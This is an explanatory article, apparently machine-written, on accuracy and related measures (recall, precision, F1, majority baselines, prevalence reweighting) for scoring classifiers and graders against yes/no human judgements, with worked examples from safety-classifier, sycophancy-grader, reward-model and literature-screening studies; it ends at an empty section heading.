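# Accuracy as the main metric for comparing model predictions with yes/no human judgements

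## How a model is scored against yes/no human judgements

Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's yes/no answer matches the human one. Researchers report it for content filters that detect harmful messages, search systems that decide whether a document is relevant to a query, and programs that check whether an answer is correct. They also use it to check graders, which are models that give yes/no verdicts on the output of other models, usually because there is too much output for people to read. Users first compare a grader's verdicts with human ones on a sample.

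*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often three Arabic language models give unsafe replies to harmful requests. The researchers needed a classifier to grade nearly 149,000 replies. Several existing classifiers, called safeguard models, label a text safe or unsafe. To find out which to trust, the researchers had two experts label a sample of 1,440 replies, with a third person settling disagreements, and compared each safeguard model's labels with the human ones. Qwen3Guard matched the human label on 84.7% of the replies and PolyGuard on 59.0%.

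PolyGuard's accuracy was 59.0%, but labelling every reply safe would score 57.6%, because the experts judged 830 of the 1,440 replies safe. PolyGuard caught 41 of the 610 unsafe replies (6.7%), while Qwen3Guard caught 89.0%.

In one category, the sexual exploitation of children, accuracy ranks the two safeguards in the opposite order. The sample had 120 replies, 33 of them unsafe. PolyGuard scored 73.3%, the always-safe rule 72.5% and Qwen3Guard 70.8%. Yet PolyGuard caught only 3 of the 33 unsafe replies, while Qwen3Guard caught 29. The accuracy gap is three replies in 120, which could easily be luck, but the gap of 26 in unsafe replies caught is very unlikely to be.

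### From human judgement to score

The share of "yes" cases in a test set affects the accuracy figure, and it depends partly on how researchers choose the items to be judged. Abdelnasser and colleagues, for example, drew their sample so that about half the replies had been flagged by at least one safeguard, because they needed enough unsafe replies to test on.

People then answer the yes/no question for each item, and the researchers turn their answers into a reference label, which counts as the correct answer. The simplest approach is to use one judge. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), one annotator labelled 200 replies and reported high confidence in 199 of them, so the confidence ratings do little to separate doubtful cases from clear ones. When two judges disagree, a third person can decide, as in the Arabic study, or the two can talk until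 they agree, as two annotators did when labelling 400 generated images in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026). Three image classifiers then matched those labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images, and the researchers adopted the most accurate one. With larger groups, researchers can set a cut-off. In *Bielik Guard* (2026), on safety classifiers for Polish, a text belongs to a category such as hate or self-harm if at least 60% of its annotators put it there.

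Majority vote among three people is another common rule. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) use it in *From Preference Data to Personalization* to check a grader that decides whether a language model's reply is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with the user when the situation calls for correction. Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies "yes" or "no" without seeing the grader's labels. They then discussed their disagreements, and anyone who remained unconvinced kept their own answer. The majority answer became the reference label, which was "yes" for 131 replies and "no" for 168. The grader matched it on 275 of the 299 replies, an accuracy of 92.0%.

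The choice of rule can change that figure a good deal. Even after their discussion, the three researchers said "yes" to 139, 130 and 110 replies, while the grader said "yes" to 155. If the strictest researcher had been the only judge, the same grader with the same answers would have scored at most 85.5%. That researcher gave a clear answer on 297 replies, and the grader said "yes" to 43 more of those than the researcher did, so there would have been at least 43 mismatches.

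A mismatch also does not show its own cause. The model may be wrong, the human label may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow more than one defensible answer (*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 2026). *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested a grader for legal questions, shows how the third case can arise. The grader and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. The raters accepted an answer that the grader rejected in 10.8% of cases, and the reverse happened in 0.9%. Some answers, for example, fit the facts but leave out detail, so a strict marker fails them and a lenient one passes them. Unless the instructions say how much detail a correct answer needs, neither marker is plainly wrong.

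Some items get no clear answer because a judge picks "cannot decide" or the judges split evenly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept two replies that had one "cannot decide" each, since the other two judges had said "yes". In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people judged 185 replies to harmful requests, and two of their ratings on whether a reply was unsafe were uncertain. The researchers left these ratings out when they calculated how often the two people agreed, rather than counting them as "no". They later settled the open cases themselves so that the reference labels covered all 185 replies. Other researchers drop unclear items permanently, so their scores describe only the items with clear answers.

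A grader may also have an "I cannot assess this" option. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, note that a grader typically abstains because the text lacks the evidence, whereas a person typically abstains because the criterion is ambiguous for that item. They reviewed 24 papers on graders and found that researchers treat ties, invalid outputs and abstentions in many different ways and almost never report the treatment as a deliberate choice. A reader who sees only the accuracy figure often cannot tell how many items it is based on.

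Researchers also have to convert the model's output to yes or no. Many classifiers produce a number between 0 and 1, and researchers read anything above a threshold, often 0.5, as "yes". Other models use more than two labels. Qwen3Guard sorts replies into safe, controversial and unsafe, and its 84.7% comes from a strict setting in which "controversial" counts as unsafe. Once every remaining item has a yes or no from both the model and the human judges, researchers count the matches.

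### The four counts and the measures built on them

Scoring requires treating one of the two answers as the "yes", called the positive class. Researchers usually choose whatever they are looking for, even if it is undesirable, so in a safety test the positive class is normally the harmful reply. Prevalence is the share of items whose reference label is positive. In the sycophancy test, the positive class is inappropriate agreement, and prevalence is 131 out of 299, or 43.8%.

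Each item then falls into one of four groups, and the sizes of these groups make up the confusion matrix. The numbers here are again from the sycophancy grader.

- True positives (TP): people said yes and the grader said yes. There were 131.
- False negatives (FN): people said yes and the grader said no. There were none.
- False positives (FP): people said no and the grader said yes. There were 24.
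- True negatives (TN): people said no and the grader said no. There were 144.

All the usual measures are fractions of these counts. N stands for the total number of items.

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading | Sycophancy grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | Of all items, the share on which model and reference label match | 275/299 = 92.0% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Of the items people marked yes, the share the model also marks yes | 131/131 = 100% |
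| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Of the items people marked no, the share the model also marks no | 144/168 = 85.7% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Of the items the model marks yes, the share people also marked yes | 131/155 = 84.5% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | One figure that combines precision and recall | 262/286 = 91.6% |

The grader flagged every reply that the human majority had marked, along with 24 that the majority had not. The 92.0% accuracy alone does not show that all the mismatches were of this kind. Papers often also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for the amount expected by chance.

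The names of these measures vary between fields. Recall is also called sensitivity or true-positive rate, and precision is also called positive predictive value (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026). *Performance metrics in machine learning*, the guide cited here, also lists the cases in which a measure is undefined. A model that never answers "yes" has no precision, because the formula divides by the number of its "yes" answers, which is zero.

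Recall divides the number of true positives by the number of human "yes" labels, while precision divides it by the number of "yes" answers from the model. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a detector had to recognise replies in which a model declines to commit to an answer. People found 33 such replies among 100. The detector flagged 43, including 30 of those 33. Its recall was therefore 30/33, or 90.9%, and its precision 30/43, or 69.8%. Its accuracy was 84%.

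F1 for that detector is 78.9%, slightly below the ordinary average of its precision and recall, 80.3%, because F1 is a harmonic mean, which lies closer to the smaller of two numbers. The difference is small when precision and recall are close. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, however, the ordinary average is 55% and F1 is 18%, so a model needs both to be high to get a high F1.

Precision and recall can both be far from the accuracy measured on the same test. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a grader that judged whether software tools had acceptably combined two programmers' conflicting changes to the same program. With "acceptable" as the positive class, the grader had an accuracy of 78.1%, a precision of 100% and a recall of 64.6% on 292 cases with human labels. Those percentages correspond to 181 results that people found acceptable,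 of which the grader accepted 117 and rejected 64. It accepted none that people had rejected. The grader could therefore suit someone who wants to be sure that whatever it passes is sound, but its count of acceptable results would be about a third too low.

### Two models on the same 1,000 replies

In an invented example, people read 1,000 chatbot replies and mark 100 of them as harmful. "Harmful" is the positive class, so prevalence is 10%. Models A and B each label the same replies. The table also includes a rule that answers "not harmful" every time. The accuracy of always giving the more common answer, as this rule does, is called the majority baseline.

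| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 30 | 870 | 93.0% |
| Model B | 90 | 10 | 110 | 790 | 88.0% |
| Always "not harmful" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 90.0% |

Model A makes 70 mistakes by missing 40 harmful replies and flagging 30 harmless ones. Model B makes 120 by missing 10 harmful replies and flagging 110 harmless ones. The constant answer makes 100 by missing every harmful reply. Accuracy therefore ranks A above the constant answer and B below it, although B flags 90 of the 100 harmful replies and the constant answer flags none.

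## When accuracy is a sound headline number

In the invented example, Model A had higher accuracy than Model B (93.0% against 88.0%), although B caught 30 more harmful replies. Ranking A first is right if the 1,000 replies are a fair sample of what the chatbot writes and a missed harmful reply does as much damage as a false alarm. Under those conditions, only the total number of mistakes matters, and A makes fewer. Some tests meet both conditions, and accuracy has practical advantages even in tests that do not.

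### Practical advantages

Accuracy stays the same whichever answer counts as "yes", while precision and F1 can change a great deal. With "harmful" as the positive class, Model A has a precision of 66.7% and an F1 of 63.2%. With "harmless" as the positive class, the same 1,000 answers give a precision of 95.6% and an F1 of 96.1%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on choosing graders, lists this kind of symmetry among three properties that a good measure should have. Accuracy lacks another of the three, a score that does not change with prevalence.

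Accuracy also always has a value, unlike precision and recall. Recall, for example, is undefined when a test set has no positive items. This can happen when researchers split their results into small categories, some of which may have no harmful replies.

The uncertainty of an accuracy figure is easy to work out. Each item scores 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and accuracy is the average of those scores. The standard error is √(a(1 − a)/N), where a is the accuracy and N is the number of items. It measures how much accuracy would typically vary between samples of the same size. For Model A it is 0.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 91.4% to 94.6%. The sycophancy grader scored 92.0% on 299 replies, and its interval extends about 3 points either side. F1 has no equally short formula because its denominator also varies from sample to sample.

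Accuracy is also calculated the same way as raw agreement between two people, which is the share of items on which they give the same answer, so researchers can compare a model and a person on one scale. *TasteBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict people's responses to food products, does this for pairs of products. The median panellist agreed with the rest of the panel about which product ranked higher on 65.0% of pairs, and the best model did so on 66.1%.

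### The chance of a right answer

If the test items are a random sample of the cases a model will be given, accuracy estimates the chance that its next answer will be right. Abdelnasser and colleagues, however, deliberately included many flagged replies in their Arabic sample, so Qwen3Guard's 84.7% accuracy is not its chance of correctly labelling a random reply from their full set.

Accuracy also ranks models correctly when both errors cost the same. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, derive this from a simple cost model. A wrong "yes" costs c and a wrong "no" costs 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. The average cost per item, which they call regret, is

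R = (c × FP + (1 − c) × FN) / N.

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, c is 1/2 and the regret R is (FP + FN)/2N, or half the share of wrong answers. Accuracy is then 1 − 2R, so the more accurate model always has the lower regret. In this case, Model A has a regret of 0.035 and Model B 0.060. For other values of c, the more accurate model can have the higher regret.

Flores and colleagues consider accuracy meaningful only when both kinds of error are equally bad, prevalence is stable and people agree on the trade-off. They argue that real decisions rarely meet these conditions. Their example is criminal sentencing, where accuracy would treat a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad.

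Accuracy is nevertheless the most common measure in much of machine learning. The same researchers had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with yes/no classifiers, 55.8% reported accuracy at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 33.6% reported accuracy and 78.8% reported AUC-ROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one. The pattern held with a stronger model, and the researchers checked a handful of papers by hand. The survey counts every paper that reports accuracy, so it does not show how often accuracy was the headline number. It also includes classifiers whose labels did not come from people.

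### Choosing the better of two answers

Researchers often show people two answers and ask which is better, instead of asking for a verdict on each. The model then chooses between the same two answers. The labels are "first" and "second", which describe only the position of the answers. If researchers shuffle the order, the better answer comes first in about half of the pairs, so prevalence is about 50%, and always picking the first answer scores about the same as a coin toss. The two kinds of error are also equally serious, since either way the model has preferred the worse answer.

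Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for graders that judge each reply separately, but they accept plain accuracy for paired comparisons because the labels are balanced. *RewardBench* (2024), a typical case, tests reward models, which give each reply a numerical score that developers use when training language models. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse reply, and the reward model is right if it scores the better one higher. A random model gets 50%.

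The chance level depends on the number of options. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which Collot and colleagues cite on this point, tests whether reward models can pick the one good reply out of four, so chance is 25%. An accuracy of 60% is a fifth of the way from chance to perfect accuracy in a two-way test, and almost half of the way in a four-way test. Malik and colleagues use a different rule for questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

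Their overall score is also an unweighted average of six subject areas, which contain between 102 and 495 prompts each. The best model scores 84.1% overall, and it is right on about 89% of the individual prompts in the five areas that use accuracy. Both figures are legitimate, but only the second is an accuracy in the sense of (TP + TN)/N, and the simple standard error applies only to that one.

The labels are balanced only if the researchers shuffle the order of the items within each pair. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, had three experts choose the better item in 250 pairs of posters, logos, book covers, technical diagrams and similar material. In the first version of the test, the better item came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a rule that always picked the first item had that accuracy. A rule that looked for a telltale word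 in the filenames scored 91.2%. On a subset of 107 pairs, shuffling the order lowered the always-first rule's accuracy from 91.6% to 49.5%.

Wu and colleagues tested five models on a shuffled version of all 250 pairs, and the models scored between 94.8% and 97.2%. Position does not explain these scores, but they are weak evidence of which model is best. All five models got all 170 pairs about books, brands and technology right, so their scores differed only because of the 80 visual pairs. Two of the models were one pair apart.

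Shuffling removes the advantage of always picking the first answer, but a model that sees both answers together may still lean towards one position. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which compares research ideas written by language models, reran 500 comparisons with the order swapped for each of 11 model judges. Ten judges gave the same verdict on overall quality between 70.6% and 92.5% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 45.0% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

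Researchers can deal with the effect of reply order by running every pair in both orders and averaging the results. If the model changes its choice when the order changes, the pair counts as half right. A model that always picks a winner and keeps its choice on 45% of pairs can therefore score at most 72.5% (45% + 55%/2). The problem does not arise in *RewardBench*, where the model scores each reply without seeing the other.

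A test with few pairs can leave models hard to tell apart. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. It averaged over both orders, because swapping the order moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The best model, Fable 5, scored 60%, against an estimated 77% for experts. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval is about 10 points either side, so most of the other models were indistinguishable from chance. The real uncertainty is probably a little larger, because the simple standard error assumes independent items and the pairs reuse 50 proposals, some up to ten times.

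### Two formats for testing grammar

Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, published CoLA, a set of 10,657 sentences from the linguistics literature, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. A model judges one sentence at a time. Since 70.5% of the sentences are acceptable, a model that accepted everything would have an accuracy of 70.5%. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman reported the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which averages 0 when a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, whatever the mix of classes. They noted that accuracy and F1 favour classifiers that lean towards the more common class.

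A year later, *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) introduced 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, and the score is accuracy. GPT-2, the best model in the test, scored 81.5%, and individual people scored 88.6%. Comparing two nearly identical sentences also avoids the need for a probability cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable sentences, which would be hard to set because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and words.

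Single-sentence and paired benchmarks are both still in use. *QFrCoLA* (2025), a set of single sentences in Quebec French, reports MCC alongside accuracy, and the paired method has spread to more than a hundred languages. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) warns against using models instead of native speakers to check the labels, because those models belong to the same family as the ones being tested.

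A model that scores well on pairs may still judge single items unreliably. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers asked versions of GPT-3 whether individual sentences were grammatically correct. Accuracy was low, though above chance, and the models tended to answer yes. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) tested the same sentences as pairs, and models scored at or near the maximum on most constructions. Anyone who wants a grader to judge replies one at a time should therefore test it on single replies.

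The choice of measure matters less when a yes/no test has equal numbers of each class. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reports accuracy for sentence pairs and balanced accuracy for yes/no questions about the same sentences. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, so plain accuracy on the yes/no questions would have equalled balanced accuracy.

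### Recovering the four counts from accuracy

Outside such balanced tests, the main weakness of accuracy is that it combines the two kinds of error. Researchers can easily fix this by also reporting the prevalence p and the model's yes-rate r, the share of items for which the model predicts yes.

Accuracy gives the total number of errors, because FN + FP = N(1 − accuracy). The two rates give the difference between them. People said yes to Np items and the model said yes to Nr items, and the true positives are in both groups, so FN − FP = N(p − r). A sum and a difference are enough to find both numbers. Subtracting the false negatives from the Np human "yes" items then gives

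TP = N(accuracy + p + r − 1)/2.

The other counts follow: FN = Np − TP, FP = Nr − TP and TN = N × accuracy − TP.

For Model A, accuracy is 0.93, prevalence is 0.10 and the yes-rate is 0.09 (90 of 1,000 replies flagged). The formula gives 1,000 × (0.93 + 0.10 + 0.09 − 1)/2 = 60 true positives, which leaves 40 false negatives, 30 false positives and 870 true negatives, as in the original table. The formula also works with counts. The sycophancy grader matched the human labels on 275 of 299 replies, with 131 "yes" labels from humans and 155 from the grader, so TP = (275 + 131 + 155 − 299)/2 = 131.

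Both extra numbers are necessary. A reader who knows only that Model A has 93% accuracy on 1,000 replies at 10% prevalence can work out that it made 70 errors, but not which kind. Recall would be 100% if all 70 were false alarms and 30% if all were missed harmful replies.

Rounding can make the recovered counts unreliable when positives are rare. If a paper rounds all three rates to whole percentages, the number of true positives among 1,000 items can be off by up to 7.5. With one decimal place, the error is below one item. Researchers who split their results into categories need to give the rates for each category, because readers can recover only the overall counts from the overall rates.

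The formula also works for paired tests, with "first" in place of "yes". Prevalence is then the share of pairs in which the better answer came first, and the yes-rate is how often the model chose the first answer. These two numbers show whether the researchers balanced the order and whether the model leans towards one position.

### Conditions for using accuracy as the headline

- The test items are a random sample of the cases that the model will meet, and the mix of cases stays stable.
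- A wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" cost about the same.
- In paired tests, the researchers shuffle the order or run both orders, and they state the chance level.
- The differences between models are larger than the sampling error.
- The researchers report prevalence and the model's yes-rate beside the accuracy, along with the number of items behind it.

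## How class balance changes what accuracy means

The same model's accuracy can change by tens of points between test sets, because accuracy also depends on the share of positive items in the set.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Suppose a test set has N items and prevalence p. People said yes to pN items, and the model also says yes to a fraction of them equal to its recall. That makes pN × recall true positives. People said no to the other (1 − p)N items, and the model also says no to a fraction equal to its specificity, which makes (1 − p)N × specificity true negatives. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

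accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × specificity.

Accuracy is therefore an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the shares of positive and negative items in the test set. In the invented example of 1,000 chatbot replies, Model A correctly labelled 60 of the 100 harmful replies and 870 of the 900 harmless ones. Its recall is 60% and its specificity 96.7%, so its accuracy is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 96.7% = 93%. Because recall has only a tenth of the weight, accuracy would drop by just six points, to 87%, if Model A missed every harmful reply and otherwise stayed the same.

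A weighted average lies between the two numbers it combines, which gives readers a quick check. As Baygin and colleagues point out, an accuracy above both recall and specificity, or below both, cannot come from the same single test set as the other two figures. Readers can also work out a prevalence that a paper leaves out:

p = (accuracy − specificity) / (recall − specificity).

For Model A this gives (93 − 96.7)/(60 − 96.7), or about 10%. This estimate is unreliable when recall and specificity are close, because the denominator is then small and rounding can change the result a lot.

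### The same two models at other prevalences

Model B correctly labelled 90 of the 100 harmful replies and 790 of the 900 harmless ones, so its recall is 90% and its specificity is 87.8%. In the table, both models' rates stay fixed and only the share of harmful replies changes.

| Share of harmful replies | Model A | Model B | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 87.8% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
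| 22.9% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 77.1% |
| 50% | 78.3% | 88.9% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 67.3% | 89.6% | 80.0% |

Model A's accuracy is 5 points higher than Model B's when 10% of replies are harmful, but more than 10 points lower when 50% are. A's specificity is 8.9 points higher and B's recall is 30 points higher, so their accuracies are equal when 8.9 × (1 − p) = 30 × p, where p is the share of harmful replies. This gives p = 8.9/38.9, or about 23%. B's accuracy hardly changes with p because its recall and specificity are nearly equal.

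The ranking of real models can reverse in the same way. In the Arabic safety study by Abdelnasser and colleagues, Qwen3Guard had an accuracy of 84.7% and PolyGuard 59.0% on a sample in which 42% of replies were unsafe. The published figures imply a specificity of about 82% for Qwen3Guard and 97% for PolyGuard. If both models kept the same sensitivity and specificity on a set with 10% unsafe replies, PolyGuard's accuracy would be about 88% and Qwen3Guard's about 82%. PolyGuard catches only 6.7% of unsafe replies, but it would have the higher accuracy on any set where fewer than about 16% of replies were unsafe.

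### The majority baseline

The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. If p is the share of "yes" judgements, the baseline is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. When 1% of judgements are "yes", the baseline is 99%, so high accuracy on a rare category can mean very little.

When "no" is the more common answer, a model beats the baseline of always saying no only if more than half of its "yes" answers are right, because each true positive gains it one match and each false positive loses it one. Model A, with 60 true positives and 30 false positives, beats the baseline, but Model B, with 90 and 110, does not. Beating the baseline gets harder as positives become rarer. If each model's true and false positive rates stay the same, Model A beats it only if more than 5.3% of replies are harmful, and Model B only if more than 12.0% are.

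Baygin and colleagues constructed a more extreme case, with 100 positives among 10,000 items. A screening model that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 495 other items has an accuracy of 94.9%, which is lower than the 99.0% a model would get by answering no every time.

A model's usefulness doesn't depend only on whether it beats the baseline. Model B falls below it but is still worth using for anyone who mainly wants to find harmful replies, while PolyGuard beat it in the Arabic study and was nearly useless. Papers should still report the baseline next to the accuracy, so that readers can see how much of the score a model could get with no skill.

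### Screening articles for systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question. Reviewers usually search databases, get thousands of articles, and read the titles and abstracts to decide which to keep. Most of the articles are irrelevant, so prevalence is low, and a relevant article rejected at this stage may never reach the review.

Delgado-Chaves, Jennings and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming literature screening*, tested 18 language models on three medical reviews that people had already screened. On average, the models made the same decision as the people on 4,294 of 4,501 articles in the first review, 1,539 of 1,650 in the second and 27 of 66 in the third. The people had kept 181, 113 and 45 articles, so rejecting everything would have matched them on 4,320 articles in the first review and 1,537 in the second, and keeping everything would have matched them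 on 45 in the third. The average model was therefore below this majority baseline in the first and third reviews and two articles above it in the second.

The paper presents the matches as cutting one screener's workload by 92%, 88% and 40%, since that person would need to read only the articles where the model's decision differed from the first screener's, plus any that the model could not classify. By that calculation, a model that rejected every article would have cut the workload slightly more in the first review, leaving 342 articles to read instead of 368. But the researchers also described the models' recall as rather poor and ranked the models by MCC.

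In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2026) re-examined the first team's published confusion matrices and reported the counts for four models on the first review. Their figures include 172 relevant articles, nine fewer than the original paper lists, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison. Two of the models gave no usable answer on five articles, so the totals for those models are slightly lower.

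| Model | Relevant, kept (TP) | Relevant, rejected (FN) | Irrelevant, kept (FP) | Irrelevant, rejected (TN) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma:7b | 0 | 172 | 0 | 4,324 | 96.2% |
| mistral-nemo:12b | 0 | 172 | 3 | 4,326 | 96.1% |
| llama3-Athene:70b | 47 | 125 | 82 | 4,242 | 95.4% |
| llama3.1:8b | 82 | 90 | 281 | 4,048 | 91.8% |

The model with the highest accuracy rejected every article it classified. The model with the lowest accuracy found the largest number of relevant articles, 82 of 172, but made the fewest correct decisions of the 18 models, 4,130. It missed more than half of the relevant articles, so it was not a good screener, but it was the most useful of the four for someone who needed to find them.

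Only 3.8% of the articles were relevant, so recall had a weight of 3.8% in accuracy and specificity had a weight of 96.2%. This is why llama3.1:8b had lower accuracy than gemma:7b. Its recall was 47.7 points higher, which added 1.8 points to its accuracy, but its specificity was 6.5 points lower, which subtracted 6.2 points.

Madeyski and colleagues then reviewed how 29 papers, including the one by Delgado-Chaves and colleagues, report such tests. Recall was the most common measure, reported in 22 papers, and 17 reported accuracy. Only 7 papers (24%) gave complete confusion matrices, and 4 others gave enough information to reconstruct them. Readers of the remaining 18 could not calculate a measure that the paper had left out. The percentages may not hold for the whole field, because the 29 papers are a convenience sample, drawn from two earlier reviews and the team's own informal searches,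 and one person extracted the data.

The largest case in the reanalysis comes from *SESR-Eval* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2025). The paper collected screening decisions on 34,528 articles from 24 published software engineering reviews and asked nine language models to make the same decisions. One of the reviews had 9,695 articles, of which 515 were relevant.

| Model | Relevant articles missed | Irrelevant articles kept | Accuracy |
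|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 326 (63.3%) | 213 | 94.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 226 (43.9%) | 331 | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30 (5.8%) | 1,743 | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10 (1.9%) | 7,598 | 21.5% |
| Rejecting everything | 515 (100%) | 0 | 94.7% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of the nine models, yet it missed 63.3% of the relevant articles and was less accurate than a rule that rejects every article. Madeyski and colleagues preferred GPT-4o, which scored highest on a version of MCC that gives each relevant article ten times the weight of an irrelevant one. With GPT-4o, people would have had to read 2,228 articles instead of 402, but they would have missed 30 relevant articles instead of 326. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest recall but left more than 8,000 articles to read.

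The researchers say they have no independent rationale for the weight of ten, but a much smaller weight would often lead to the same choice. Weighted and ordinary MCC picked different models in 12 of the 22 reviews in which both can be calculated, and in all 12 the switch happened at a weight below seven. This review is also the most striking one they found. Accuracy and ordinary MCC agreed on the best model in half of the 22 reviews, so accuracy does not always lead to a bad choice. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well screen better, but the weights would affect accuracy in the same way.

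### Comparing accuracies from different test sets

Because the weights change with the test set, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) concludes that comparing accuracies from samples with different prevalence is generally not meaningful. For example, if Model A were tested on a set with 10% harmful replies and Model B on a balanced set, A would score 93.0% and B 88.9%. Model A would look better, although B beats it by more than 10 points on the balanced set.

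Across the 24 software engineering reviews, the share of relevant articles ranges from about 1% to 100%, and the accuracy of the nine models taken together ranges from 34% to 85%. The models scored 34% on a review where 86% of the articles were relevant and 80% on one where about 1% were. Most of this 46-point difference comes from the share of relevant articles. In the first review, the models had a recall of 28% and, by the formula, a specificity of roughly two thirds. At those rates, they would have scored about 67% if only 1% of the articles had been relevant. The remaining 13 points or so come from the models rejecting irrelevant articles more accurately in the second review.

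Accuracy also depends on how researchers average across reviews. Ministral 8B, a small model, kept virtually every article, so its accuracy in each review was about equal to the share of articles that were relevant. Its accuracy over the pooled articles was 13%, because the largest reviews contain few relevant ones. When Huotala and colleagues gave each review equal weight, its accuracy rose to 34% and that of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 90% to 73%. Rejecting every article would give an accuracy of 87.8% on the pooled articles. Only three of the nine models did better, and those three had recall between 42% and 46%.

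Researchers who want to compare models across test sets can compare recall and specificity separately, or convert the accuracies to a common prevalence.

### Reweighting a balanced test set

Researchers often build test sets with about as many positives as negatives, because a random sample of a rare category would contain too few positives to learn much from. Accuracy on such a set is roughly the average of recall and specificity. To estimate accuracy in actual use, they can weight recall by the real prevalence and specificity by one minus the prevalence, then add the two.

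If Model A keeps its rates on a test set of 900 harmful and 900 harmless replies, it gets 540 of the harmful replies and 870 of the harmless ones right, so its accuracy is 1,410/1,800, or 78.3%. If the real prevalence of harmful replies is 10%, its accuracy is 0.1 × 540/900 + 0.9 × 870/900 = 93%.

Researchers can also make this correction by weighting each item, which is convenient when they want to recalculate other measures too. If p₀ is the prevalence in the test set and p is the real prevalence, each positive item gets a weight of p/p₀ and each negative item a weight of (1 − p)/(1 − p₀). In the example, the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for harmful replies and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for harmless ones. The weighted number of correct answers is 540 × 0.2 + 870 × 1.8 = 1,674, which is again 93% of 1,800.

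Correcting accuracy for real-world class balance can change it a lot. *AI4X Roadmap*, a 2025 overview of AI in science, gives an example of a classifier with 90% recall and 90% precision on a test set where 80% of cases are positive, while only 20% of real cases are. These figures imply a specificity of 60%, so accuracy is 84% on the test set and 66% in the real world.

Reweighting assumes that the model has the same recall and specificity on the test set as in real use. This requires the positives in the test set to resemble real positives, and the negatives to resemble real negatives. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) gives age, sex and stage of disease as examples of what may differ between a medical test set and real patients. If a test set contains mostly advanced cases, recall may be much lower among early-stage patients than on the test set.

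The assumption that recall and specificity stay the same when the class balance changes can fail. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compares a language model's judgements of whether texts were hateful with human judgements, using two sets of texts. Recall was almost identical, at 91.8% and 91.9%. The reported accuracy and precision imply that about 47% of the first set was hateful and 26% of the second, and that specificity rose from about 82% to 91%. Accuracy on the first set was 86.6%. Reweighting the first result to the second set's mix would have predicted a fall to about 85%, but the measured accuracy rose to 91.3%. The non-hateful texts in the second set were evidently easier for the model to recognise.

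Reweighting works well when a detector's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same across pools. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) follows one automatic detector across three pools of data in which 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the items were positive. Its precision averaged 95.5% in the first two pools but was 18.3% in the third. Calculating the third pool's precision from its prevalence, its recall and the detector's general false-alarm rate gave 17.7%. This is only a partial test of reweighting, because the calculation used the recall measured in the third pool itself.

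Weighting by human label is correct if researchers selected items only by that label. Abdelnasser and colleagues instead selected replies partly by whether a safeguard had flagged them. Their sample therefore probably contains too few unsafe replies that every safeguard missed, so its recall figures are likely to be too high. Weighting by the feature used for selection corrects this. If flagged replies made up half of a sample but 5% of the full set, each flagged reply would get a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each unflagged one 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. A single unflagged unsafe reply would then count as much as 19 flagged replies, so the corrected recall could depend on a handful of items.

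### Uncertainty with few positives

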